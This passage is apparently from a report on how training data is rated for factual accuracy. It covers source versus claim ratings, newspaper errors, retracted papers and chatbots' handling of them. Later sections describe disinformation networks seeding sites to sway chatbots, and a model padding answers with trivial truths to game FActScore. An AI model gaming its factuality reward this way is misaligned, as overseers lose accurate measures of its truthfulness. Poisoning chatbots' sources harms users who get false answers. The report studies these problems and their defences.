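The comparison also helps to explain the result from Park and colleagues. The share of bad articles from low-rated sites is almost the same in the two studies, at 32% and 33%. The share from high-rated sites was 24% when those sites were partisan and 2.5% when they were mostly large news organisations. The low-rated figures match partly by luck, because the two teams used different standards, with Aslett and colleagues asking only about an article's central claim. Even so, the main lesson for a developer is that ratings separate Reuters from a hoax site far better than they separate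 one opinionated site from another.

A longer run supports the same conclusion. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports verdicts on 155 articles chosen by this method, many of which must also have been in the shorter run. Fact-checkers rated 37 false or misleading, 102 true and 16 undetermined. Low-quality sites filled three of the five daily places, so they supplied about 93 of the 155 articles. Even if all 37 false or misleading articles came from those sites, at least 60% of the sites' articles were not rated false or misleading.

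The samples may make low-quality sites look worse than they are, because a site's most popular story could be more sensational than the rest of its output. The lists of outlets are also rough. The low-quality list included satirical sites such as the Babylon Bee, and one conservative site, IJR, appeared on both the mainstream and low-quality lists. The fact-checkers probably knew who had published each article, and they often disagreed. Their agreement score was 0.42 (coincidentally the same as the correlation), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

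Disagreement among experts limits how strongly any label can correlate with their ratings. When Resnick and colleagues had four journalists rate articles from this collection and another, the average correlation between two journalists' ratings was 0.65. If each journalist's rating is the truth plus an independent error of the same size, even a perfect measure of the truth would correlate with one journalist's ratings at only √0.65, or about 0.81. A label that correlates at 0.42 with one journalist's ratings would then correlate at about 0.52 with the truth. Each verdict in the table comes from several fact-checkers, so the adjustment there should be smaller.

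Ratings of the other sites that repeat a claim may also help predict whether it is true. In one experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded the Google results that people saw while checking an article. A site that NewsGuard scored below 60 appeared in the results for 38% of people searching about a false article and 15% of people searching about a true one. Finding such a site multiplies the odds that the article is false by about 2.5, and finding none divides them by about 1.4. Some of the low-rated results were the article itself, so the signal from other sites is weaker than this. A verifier could still use it without knowing anything about the outlet that made the claim.

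### Recognising the outlet instead of the error

A program trained on source labels can score well on a test without learning anything about truth. Every Breitbart article in the data, for example, has the same label. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the program only has to learn to recognize Breitbart articles, perhaps from their length, their headlines or a standard line asking for donations. It can then label the test articles correctly even if it can't judge their claims.

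Park and colleagues suspect that this happened in their own earlier work. They had trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, on source labels. It used features such as the number of question marks, the emotional tone, and words like "republican" and "democrat", and it was about 88% accurate. When they trained the same kind of program on the article verdicts, using the same features, it was about 75% accurate.

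A program that identified every outlet perfectly would score 100% on source labels but at most 80% on article verdicts. According to the figures for individual outlets, 80% is the highest score possible when all of an outlet's articles get the same label.

But the drop from 88% to 75% could have other causes. The second program had only about 565 articles to learn from, while the first study worked on a far larger scale. Park and colleagues compare the 75% with a baseline of 58.9% for always giving the most common answer, but 73% of their articles were mostly true, so the program did only about two points better than always answering "true". Its accuracy was 81.5% on left-leaning articles and 65.9% on right-leaning ones, which they interpret as political bias, but always answering "true" would have scored 80% and 64%. The program had evidently learned very little from the verdicts, possibly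 because a few hundred checked articles were too few.

Testing a program on outlets it has never seen is a cleaner way to detect the shortcut. Verhoeven and colleagues did this with 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, labelled reliable or unreliable according to Media Bias/Fact Check. They removed publishers' references to themselves, then trained a language model, DeBERTa-v3, to predict the labels, updating only a small part of the model. They scored it by the correlation between its predictions and the labels.

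| Articles kept out of training | Correlation on familiar kinds of article | Correlation on the articles kept out |
|---|---|---|
| From some of the publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| From all left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| From all right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| On some of the topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| On Covid-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The model lost about a quarter of its apparent skill on publishers it had not seen in training. The loss was much larger when the training data contained few publishers. When Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the most prolific publisher for each type of label, the correlation on unseen publishers fell by about 0.5, even though the model still trained on hundreds of thousands of articles. Among publishers the model had seen, each tenfold increase in a publisher's training articles nearly doubled the odds that the model would correctly classify that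 publisher's other articles. We would expect both results from a model that learns to recognise outlets.

The drop of 0.37 for right-leaning publishers is a particular problem for developers, because a model trained on reliable and unreliable outlets from the centre and left had learned signs of unreliability that mostly failed on the right. The Covid-19 result is more encouraging, since it suggests that outlets wrote about a new event much as they had written about everything else.

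Even the correlation of 0.37 measures only how well the model predicts a publisher's label, because nobody checked the individual articles. A model could reach that correlation by learning traits that many unreliable outlets share, such as an excitable tone. Torabi Asr and Taboada trained a classifier on large collections labelled by reputation and tested it on articles that fact-checkers had judged individually. They concluded that reputation was not enough to predict the accuracy of most of those articles. The results also changed with the mix of topics in the test, as they would if the classifier had learned which subjects unreliable sites often cover.

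### Whether more labels make up for worse ones

Defenders of source labels can reply that there are vastly more of them. Sharma and colleagues argue that in a large enough dataset, individual errors smooth out. If each label is wrong at random with probability ε, the difference between true and false claims shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε in the labels. The noise in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs about

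1 / (1 − 2ε)²

times as many labels to learn the same thing. For the tweets, where 17% of the labels were wrong, that is 2.3 times as many. For outlets A and B, where 32.5% were wrong, it is about eight times as many. Source labels are so much cheaper than fact-checks that, on this argument, they win easily.

The argument fails to the extent that the errors aren't random. B's 600 true claims are all wrongly labelled "false", and they share B's style, subjects and politics with the 400 false ones. Training a model on ten times as many of B's claims makes it better at recognising B's style, but no better at telling which of the claims are true. The same problem affects good outlets. The *Harbour Gazette*'s inaccurate sentence about a £40 million bypass is as calm and specific as the accurate sentences around it, and every additional *Gazette* article labelled "true" makes the model more likely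 to rate that kind of sentence as true.

Using many outlets reduces the problem because fewer quirks of style then coincide with the label, and Verhoeven and colleagues' results support this. Dropping outlets in the middle of the scale, as Sharma and colleagues did, also reduces it, but the model then learns nothing about the outlets where the label is most uncertain.

Settling how much the choice matters for a language model would require training the same model twice on the same text, once with labels from outlet ratings and once with labels from checked claims, then testing both versions on checked claims from unfamiliar outlets. None of these studies did that. Park and colleagues' two random forests came from separate studies with different amounts of data. Sharma and colleagues did train the same program on original and corrected labels, but most of the corrected labels still came from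 outlet ratings.

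## What happens to a reliable outlet's errors

The harm from labelling a reliable outlet's errors "true" depends on how many it makes and whether anyone catches them before a model learns them.

### How often newspapers are wrong

Scott Maier, a journalism professor, took 4,800 articles from 14 American daily newspapers and asked people with first-hand knowledge of the events whether the stories were accurate. They found mistakes in 61% of the stories they reviewed, according to the extract from Maier's 2005 paper that Stray published online. A similar study in 1980 had found mistakes in 47%. The 61% includes subjective errors, which are matters of judgement, but nearly half of the stories had at least one factual error, according to Porlezza and Russ-Mohl.

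American papers are not unusually inaccurate. In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl used the same method on regional dailies and found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, compared with 48% in the United States.

These rates are far higher than the 2.5% of mainstream articles that fact-checkers judged false or misleading in Aslett and colleagues' sample. But those fact-checkers judged each article's central claim, while Maier counted any factual error, however small. Maier also assumed that the people in the stories were right and the reporters wrong, which can't always have been true.

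In a follow-up, people found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, about half of those they reviewed (Slate describes the study). That averages just over one error per story reviewed. If the average story contains twenty checkable claims, about 5% of them are wrong, the same rate as for the invented outlet A, and if it contains ten, about 10% are.

The newspapers corrected 23 of the 1,220 flawed stories, just under 2%, and no paper corrected more than 4.2% of its own. One reason is that editors seldom hear about their mistakes. Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that about nine in ten people who spotted an error didn't tell the newspaper, often because they thought the error was too small or expected a complaint to achieve nothing. They had reason to expect that, since according to Slate, 130 people asked for a correction and only four corrections followed.

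These studies are old, and online newspapers can now fix a story in seconds. Still, a developer who relied on published corrections to find errors would have missed about 98% of the flawed stories in Maier's study.

### One false paper, three methods

In February 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that purported to link the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine with autism. Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019) describe the response in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*. Critics soon pointed out that the study was small and that there was no evidence of a higher risk across the population. Later researchers could not reproduce its conclusions. In 2004, ten of the authors withdrew the interpretation that the vaccine causes autism, and in 2010 the journal retracted the whole paper because it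 contained false claims.

The three methods would have treated the claim "The MMR vaccine causes autism" differently over those years. To illustrate joint estimation with invented numbers, suppose that each study is right 80% of the time, that the odds were even beforehand, and that one independent study had contradicted Wakefield by 1999 and four had by 2005. Each study then multiplies or divides the odds by four.

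| Year | Label from the journal's reputation | Careful claim check | Joint estimate that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | True | Unproven | 50% |
| 2005 | True | Unsupported or false | 1.5% |
| 2011 | True, unless the developer removes retracted papers | False | 0.4% |

The source label stays the same throughout because *The Lancet* remained a leading journal. The joint estimate had nearly reached its final value by 2005, five years before the full retraction, because contrary studies change the estimate even when the journal has not acted.

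But the joint estimate depends on what counts as an independent source. Many newspapers reported Wakefield's claim. If a program treats eight of them as independent sources, each right 60% of the time, its estimate rises from 50% to 96% in 1999 and from 1.5% to 29% in 2005. Scientific papers are not always independent either. Suelzer and colleagues found 94 works that cited Wakefield's paper approvingly, and he was an author of 15 of them.

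The claim check assumes that someone examined the evidence and returned to it later. In 1999, a verifier that only looked for a reputable page supporting the claim would have found *The Lancet* and accepted the claim. The wording also matters, because "*The Lancet* published a study reporting a link between MMR and autism" was true in all three years.

This case is unusually easy for a model. Of the 1,153 works that Suelzer and colleagues analysed, 73% criticised the paper and only 8% supported it. A developer who kept every reputable medical journal would therefore keep 838 criticisms along with the original. The *Harbour Gazette*'s mistake about the bypass will never attract that much attention.

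### Why the outlet's score barely changes

A source score summarises a large body of work, so one mistake hardly affects it. If the *Gazette* publishes 180,000 checkable claims a year, one more false claim lowers its accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The error may not change NewsGuard's score at all, because a site fails the false-content criterion only if it publishes such content at a significant level.

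When the aim is to judge the outlet, it is sensible for a good newspaper to keep its high score after a mistake, because its next article is probably about as reliable as its last. But the same score is misleading when a developer uses it to label the mistake itself. Models can add to the problem. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model, for example, learned false definitions from a tag that was usually right.

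A correction can even raise an outlet's score, since NewsGuard gives 12.5 points for correcting errors well. Suppose two newspapers are otherwise identical, but only one earns those points. Under the weighting formula exp(R/β), with β at 0.5, every passage from the higher-scoring newspaper counts 28% more in training. If the developer copied that newspaper's website before the correction appeared, the extra weight also applies to the uncorrected story.

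Rewarding corrections encourages better journalism, but the one correction a year that NewsGuard normally expects shows very little about how many errors a paper has not corrected. In Maier's study, papers left nearly all their errors uncorrected.

### Corrections that arrive late or on another page

Developers collect most training text before training begins. If they copy the *Gazette*'s article in May and the paper corrects it in June, the training text will contain only the wrong price. Copying the article later may not help, because the correction can be on a separate page while other sites keep repeating the original price. The model will then be more likely to give the wrong price, because it appears more often in the text.

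Scientific journals have a more formal system for withdrawing bad work, but it has similar gaps. Suelzer and colleagues report that *The Lancet* and the citation database Web of Science add the word "retracted" to a paper's title. PubMed, the main database of medical papers, shows a banner but doesn't change the title. The journal *JAMA* puts a watermark on the page, but the watermark disappears when someone exports the paper's details to reference software. A developer who collects titles and abstracts would therefore see some retractions and miss others.

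MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that many publishers issue the retraction notice as a separate article, and that authors leave copies of their papers on other websites. Publishers also use several labels, including "correction", "erratum" and "expression of concern", for a wide range of problems.

Researchers keep citing papers after they are retracted. Between 2011 and 2018, 28% of the works that cited Wakefield's paper did not mention either retraction, though the share had fallen to about 11% by 2018. For less famous papers, a retraction may have little effect on citations. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* examined 792 retracted papers that had citations. Of these, 78% were cited at least once after retraction, and 30% were cited more often after retraction than before. If a retracted paper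 is deleted from a training set, the later papers that cite it remain, and they may repeat its findings as fact.

Even a notice in the right place may not be enough. Slocum and colleagues' model treated plausible falsehoods as true despite warnings at the top of every document.

### What models know about retractions

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed papers. Most had been retracted, and the rest had been corrected or had prompted serious concerns. The model assessed each paper 30 times from its title and abstract. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers got an average grade of "internationally excellent" or better.

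They then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers were positive, counting "partly true". Some of these claims may be true, since a retraction removes the evidence for a finding without disproving it. But the model also affirmed that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil of that species is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. It was more careful about prominent health claims, including some about Covid-19.

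Timing explains very little of this result. Journals had retracted all but three of the 61 claims' papers before the model's training data ended.

Models may have read about the retractions without connecting them with the papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models directly, without web access, about 161 prominent papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All three recognised the same 14 papers. Independent guesses would have overlapped on about half a paper, so the models had evidently learned something from their training text. However, they were usually wrong about why a paper was retracted.

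The models may have known more than the prompt drew out. They often replied that nothing in the title and abstract indicated a retraction, as though they had been asked only about the supplied text. On sound papers from eight journals, they wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of the answers that Thelwall could score.

Chatbots asked to identify retracted papers wrongly flagged sound ones much more often when the author was notorious. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots by Metze and colleagues. Their list included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions on Retraction Watch's leaderboard, and 32 by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's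 sound papers, but only about 4.5% of the other J. Boldts' papers. The chatbots' answers seem to have depended on the author's reputation rather than on facts about each paper, which would amount to an informal source rating, though the papers' subjects may also have affected the answers.

### Whether searching solves the problem

A model that searches the web could in principle check whether a paper has been retracted. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues gave nine free AI tools five tasks for each of 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). The tasks included writing an overview of the topic, summarising the paper, and saying whether and why the journal had retracted it.

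| Tool | Papers with all five tasks right | Papers used in topic overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools are designed for research, yet they did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the tools relied on databases that were slow to record retractions. The scoring was strict, since calling a paper "controversial" counted as a failure.

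Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked chatbots to name the study behind each of 93 conclusions about stem cells, all from retracted papers. Naming the retracted paper was therefore correct, and the useful measure is how often the chatbot also mentioned the retraction. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned a retraction in nearly two-thirds of those. Grok 3 did so in 69 and mentioned a retraction in just under half. DeepSeek-V3 invented references in 82 answers.

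Adding retraction data produced the most encouraging result. When MIT Technology Review tested Consensus in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers, the tool cited 18 of them without a warning. Consensus then added retraction records from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and in August the tool cited only five. All these systems date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better, particularly if they check retraction records by default.

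Consensus improved by using ratings of individual papers, and nobody had to check every claim in them. A score for the journal would not have helped. A developer could use the same records to clean training text. Thelwall and colleagues assembled a list of 56,705 retracted or questionable papers from just two databases. The list would not include copies under other titles or later papers that repeat the findings, and Ivan Oransky, co-founder of Retraction Watch, says that nobody has the resources to make such a database complete.

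### Errors that nobody checks

Claim ratings could catch a good outlet's uncorrected errors, but only if someone chooses to check the claims that contain them. Fact-checkers look for claims that people might doubt, and few readers would doubt the *Gazette*'s report of the price of a bypass.

Fact-checkers also couldn't keep up with the errors. At just over one error per story, a newspaper that publishes fifty stories a day makes about 19,000 errors a year. Five such newspapers would make more errors than all the fact-checkers in Quelle and colleagues' worldwide collection could check. There are few figures on how many fact-checks concern mainstream outlets, but the number must be tiny compared with the number of errors.

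A developer could check a random sample of claims instead of waiting for suspicious ones. If five of 100 random claims from the *Gazette* are wrong, its true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. This makes the paper's source score more accurate, but it identifies only the five errors in the sample.

Maier's approach shows that people with direct knowledge of a story could find more of these errors. The council's treasurer knows what the bypass cost, just as the people in the stories Maier studied knew what had happened. But most of them never told the newspaper, and unless they published the facts elsewhere, neither a verifier searching the web nor joint estimation can find the errors.

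### True stories that mislead

An outlet can also mislead readers without making an error. In November 2022 *The Washington Post* ran the headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) gives this headline as an example of a true statement that someone could use to argue that vaccines don't work.

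The arithmetic shows why that argument fails. If 8,000 of a town's 10,000 people are vaccinated, and vaccination cuts the risk of dying of Covid from 1% to 0.3%, then 24 vaccinated and 20 unvaccinated people die. The vaccinated make up 55% of the deaths, even though the vaccine reduced each vaccinated person's risk by 70%.

A source label would mark the headline true because the *Post* is a reputable newspaper, and a claim check would do so because the headline is accurate. Joint estimation would also mark it true, since other reliable sources would report the same figures. A model that repeated the headline would score 1.0 on factual precision and earn the all-or-nothing reward.

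*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combines experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning. It estimates how 13,206 vaccine-related links affected Americans' willingness to get vaccinated against Covid-19, and compares links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged with unflagged links that raised doubts about vaccines.

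The unflagged stories were less persuasive than the flagged falsehoods, but far more people saw them, according to MIT Sloan (2024). Their total effect was 46 times as large. Because each view had less effect, they must have had more than 46 times as many views. Credible mainstream outlets published most of these stories, according to ScienceAlert, and some of the most viewed were about rare deaths after vaccination. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* gives the example of a factual article about a healthy young person who died after getting the vaccine.

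The figure of 46 is an estimate extrapolated from the experimental results to Facebook's users. Fact-checkers were also already at work on the platform, and the flagged posts might have spread further without them. Even so, a developer who removed every flagged falsehood from this material would leave most of the estimated harm in place.

Goel and colleagues studied how people use mainstream articles to support false stories. They examined links that a panel of 1.6 million American Twitter users shared between May 2018 and November 2021, and identified "fake news" outlets by NewsGuard's criterion on false content. They then found mainstream articles that people who shared links to those outlets also tended to share, and compared them with other articles from the same mainstream outlets.

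A program reduced each text to simple narratives of the form "vaccine causes shingles" and checked which of them also appeared in fake news or in claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Mainstream articles that people shared alongside fake news contained 0.94 such narratives on average, compared with 0.58 in other mainstream articles. After the researchers allowed for the political leanings of the articles' audiences, the odds of containing at least one were about 1.24 times as high for the articles shared alongside fake news.

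The difference is modest, and the measure is crude. One of the narratives was the true claim that Russia hacked the Democratic National Committee, which fake news sites had often mentioned in order to deny. An article that debunks a false story can also contain that story's narrative. One of the 18 main tests, on outlets that NewsGuard rates as trustworthy, found no significant difference (p = 0.89). The study is better evidence that people use accurate reporting in misleading ways than of how often they do.

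Some of these articles were misleading only in their headlines. *The Hill* ran a headline that began "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant", above a report that experts were urging more people to get vaccinated. Others were old reports of real problems with earlier vaccines, which people shared years later as if they were about the current ones. Dating each claim would help with the old reports, but not with the misleading headlines.

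Claim rating could deal with some of these cases by checking what a statement implies as well as what it says. A verifier would reject "Vaccinated people are more likely to die of Covid than unvaccinated people" even though it accepts the *Post*'s headline. But someone would first have to decide that readers draw this conclusion from the headline, and different readers draw different conclusions. Fact-checkers' "missing context" verdicts could help, but only if the developer keeps them.

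Allen, Watts and Rand measured the effect on readers, which avoids guessing what readers will infer but measures persuasion instead of truth. An accurate warning about a side effect would also make people less willing to be vaccinated, and a model trained to avoid that effect would learn to leave the warning out.

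## How each kind of rating can be gamed

The *Harbour Gazette* misreported the cost of the bypass by mistake, but once ratings affect what models learn, people who want to mislead have a reason to seek good ratings for bad material. A model can also game a rating without anyone planning it, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward. Outsiders are the main threat to source ratings, while both outsiders and the model in training can game claim ratings.

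### Sites that look like local newspapers

In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of seven chatbots' answers about American elections. The questions involved twelve sites that look like local newspapers but have political backers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text.

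| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so chance could explain many of the differences. NewsGuard also chose its questions with the sites in mind, so 48.2% is not the rate for ordinary election questions. It counted citations rather than false statements, and a partisan site can report accurately, as the low-rated political sites in Park and colleagues' sample usually did. NewsGuard sells source labels for chatbots, so it benefits from publicity about the problem.

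The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often, so publishing more may help a site get cited.

The names of two sites in Alaska don't reveal who is behind them. A group called American Independent Media is behind *The Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned One Nation is behind *The Alaska Navigator*. The *Juneau Independent*, a local news outlet, reported this and had to add that it had no connection with *The Alaska Independent*. A program that judged outlets by their names and appearance could easily confuse the two *Independents*.

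Some sites that imitate news outlets publish outright falsehoods. In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from a Russian network of 167 sites posing as local news outlets. The chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers, even though *The New York Times* had run a front-page article about the network's creator the month before.

A site that imitates a news outlet can earn part of a source score by publishing the right disclosures. NewsGuard gives 25 of its 100 points for naming the owner, the people in charge and the writers, and for labeling advertising. But the named owner must be the real one, and a person reviews each site, so a site that hides its backers should lose points. Scores that a program predicts from a site's text and links have no such safeguard.

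The usual defence against lookalike sites is to check who owns a site before scoring it, with the developer treating it as unrated until then. This also delays honest newcomers, such as a new local paper with three reporters.

### Borrowed reputations

Another way to game a rating is to use a score that somebody else earned. Under the weighting formula exp(R/β), with β at 0.5, a passage with the *Gazette*'s score of 90 counts about four times as much in training as the same passage with a hoax site's score of 20.

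A cloned site copies a real outlet's design and uses a similar web address. It may fool a reader, but a program that looks up scores by exact domain won't give it the real outlet's score. The danger is greater when a developer has kept an article's text and headline but not its address. The models that Liao and Cao tested could identify the source only by the outlet's name, and they responded strongly to it.

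Matching the exact address doesn't help if the domain has changed hands. Suppose the *Gazette* closes and a buyer fills its website with invented stories. The site keeps its score of 90 until a rater notices. The remedy is to give every score a start and end date and suspend it when the ownership changes. The *Gazette*'s old articles would keep their score, and the new ones would have none.

Outsiders can also place material on a domain that still deserves its reputation. Many news sites carry sponsored articles, guest posts or readers' comments, and a score for the whole domain covers all of them. NewsGuard penalises unlabelled advertising, but a site that fails only on that still scores 92.5 out of 100. A developer can exclude the parts of a site that outsiders write, or score them separately.

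### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of Kremlin-linked websites that publish false claims in bulk. According to NewsGuard, as reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network aims to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade readers directly. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. An article in Lawfare likewise argues that state-backed outlets imitate real news organisations, often mainly to get false claims into AI models.

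*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this account. A data void is a subject on which reputable sources have published very little, so a search turns up whatever else exists. On one day in April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions each. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

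| Questions | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 |
| Three on widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five on obscure details from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The researchers argue that if the network had successfully manipulated the models, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for choosing obscure questions, and for mixing answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

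The criticism of the 33% figure is fair, and the pattern in the table fits a data void. But a network that deliberately wrote about subjects reputable outlets ignore would produce the same pattern, and the researchers accept that people can create data voids on purpose. The test also used only thirteen questions, and because the chatbots could search the web, it can't show whether Pravda's text had entered their training data.

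Whether the explanation is manipulation or neglect matters less to a developer than it might seem, because a source rating can exclude the network's domains once somebody has listed them. The question then has no good source, and the right answer is "I don't know". The chatbots showed some caution. Of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site, only four used it to support a false claim, though about a third of the rest presented it as part of a set of "conflicting reports".

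### Repetition

Copying also works on a model without access to search. In the earlier bridge example, 60 web pages gave the opening year as 1931 and 40 gave 1913, and the model learned those proportions. Someone could make 1913 the more common answer by adding 21 pages that repeat it.

Source weighting makes this harder. If the original pages all score 90 and the copies score 20, each copy counts about a quarter as much as an original, so it would take 82 copies instead of 21. That many copies would still cost little to make. Deleting low-scoring sites would stop the copies until they appeared on new, unrated domains. Developers can also remove duplicate pages before training, although rewritten copies are harder to find than exact ones.

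Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether a source's standing keeps a model from being swayed by repetition in its prompt. They gave 13 open models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, and credited the facts to invented sources. With no repetition, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals or social media users. Eleven of the 13 put both institutions above both kinds of individual. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, and follower counts are easy to inflate.

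The researchers then gave the models conflicting versions from a government agency and social media users, and varied how the users' version appeared. The table shows the average change in the models' preferences under each arrangement, in percentage points.

| The social media version | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Appeared twice, credited to two users | 33.9 |
| Appeared twice, credited to the same user | 30.0 |
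| Appeared once, credited to two users | 6.2 |

Every model switched to the social media version when the text appeared twice, but the models stayed with the government when it appeared once with two users' names on it. A sensible reader would do nearly the reverse, because a second witness adds evidence that a repeated statement doesn't.

Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to answer when a table appeared twice as the untrained model had answered when it appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repeating an unattributed claim against a government source from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. For social media users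 against the government, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The training examples included neither governments nor social media users, so the improvement extended to kinds of source the model had not been trained on.

The setting was very simple, in that the models chose between two answers without reasoning first, the facts came in tables, and the repeated tables were identical. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting the duplicates would have worked just as well there. The training also preserves the model's existing ranking of sources, including any undue trust in the *Gazette*.

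### Padding an answer with trivial truths

Claim ratings don't need an outside attacker, because a model can raise its own score by adding statements that can't be wrong. If S of an answer's T claims are true and the model adds n trivial truths, factual precision becomes

(S + n) / (T + n)

An answer that gives the right opening month for the bypass but the wrong price has a precision of 0.5. Adding eight true claims such as "The bypass is a road" raises its precision to 0.9, even though the price is still wrong.

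Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how far FActScore can be gamed by fine-tuning two models to write biographies made up of either trivial facts or the same safe facts repeated. They scored the biographies with FActScore, both alone and with their own defence, Core.

| Model and style | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
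| Mistral 7B, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that knows very little about most people, scored 28 points higher by writing trivia than a far more capable model did by writing ordinary biographies. SAFE, which checks claims against search results, was no harder to game. Mistral raised its score from 61.7% to 84.8% by writing trivial facts.

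In another test, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added padding. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with Core.

Core works between the splitting of an answer into claims and the checking of those claims. It starts from a list of facts that would be true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists", and gives each claim c in the answer the weight

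w(c) = −log P(c | trivial facts)

where P is a small model's estimate of how likely the claim is, given those facts. A claim that is 99% likely gets a weight of 0.01, and one that is 1% likely gets 4.6. Core then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another, and drops anything the trivial facts already imply. The verifier checks only what is left. "He is a footballer", "He plays football" and "He is a player in a football league" can't all count.

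Core should lower an honest model's score only slightly. When *DnDScore* (2024) applied it to ordinary model answers, most FActScores changed by less than two percent. But in Jiang and colleagues' own tests on medical questions, Core lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers by 12 points. Core also relies on small models to judge what implies what, so it inherits their mistakes.

Developers can use Core in a reward or choose a formula whose score doesn't rise with padding, such as the all-or-nothing reward. Subtracting 0.6 points per claim is not enough, because each trivial true claim still adds a net 0.4.

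### True statements that add up to a false story

Suppose the council awarded the bypass contract in March, and in June the contractor hired the mayor's daughter. A model writes, "The contractor hired the mayor's daughter. The council awarded it the contract." Both sentences are true, but in that order they suggest a bribe.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes. They had a model split each summary into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up as a new narrative. In one original summary, a man is violent before a couple breaks up and the woman goes out with somebody else. The reordered version makes her outing look like the cause of the violence. Two people reviewed a sample and judged that nearly all the reordered summaries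 changed the meaning but not the events.

The measure was how often a checker gave the honest summary a higher score than the misleading one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | Honest summary scored higher |
|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, the best existing method that checks piece by piece | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, reading the whole summary | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' own method | 65.3% |

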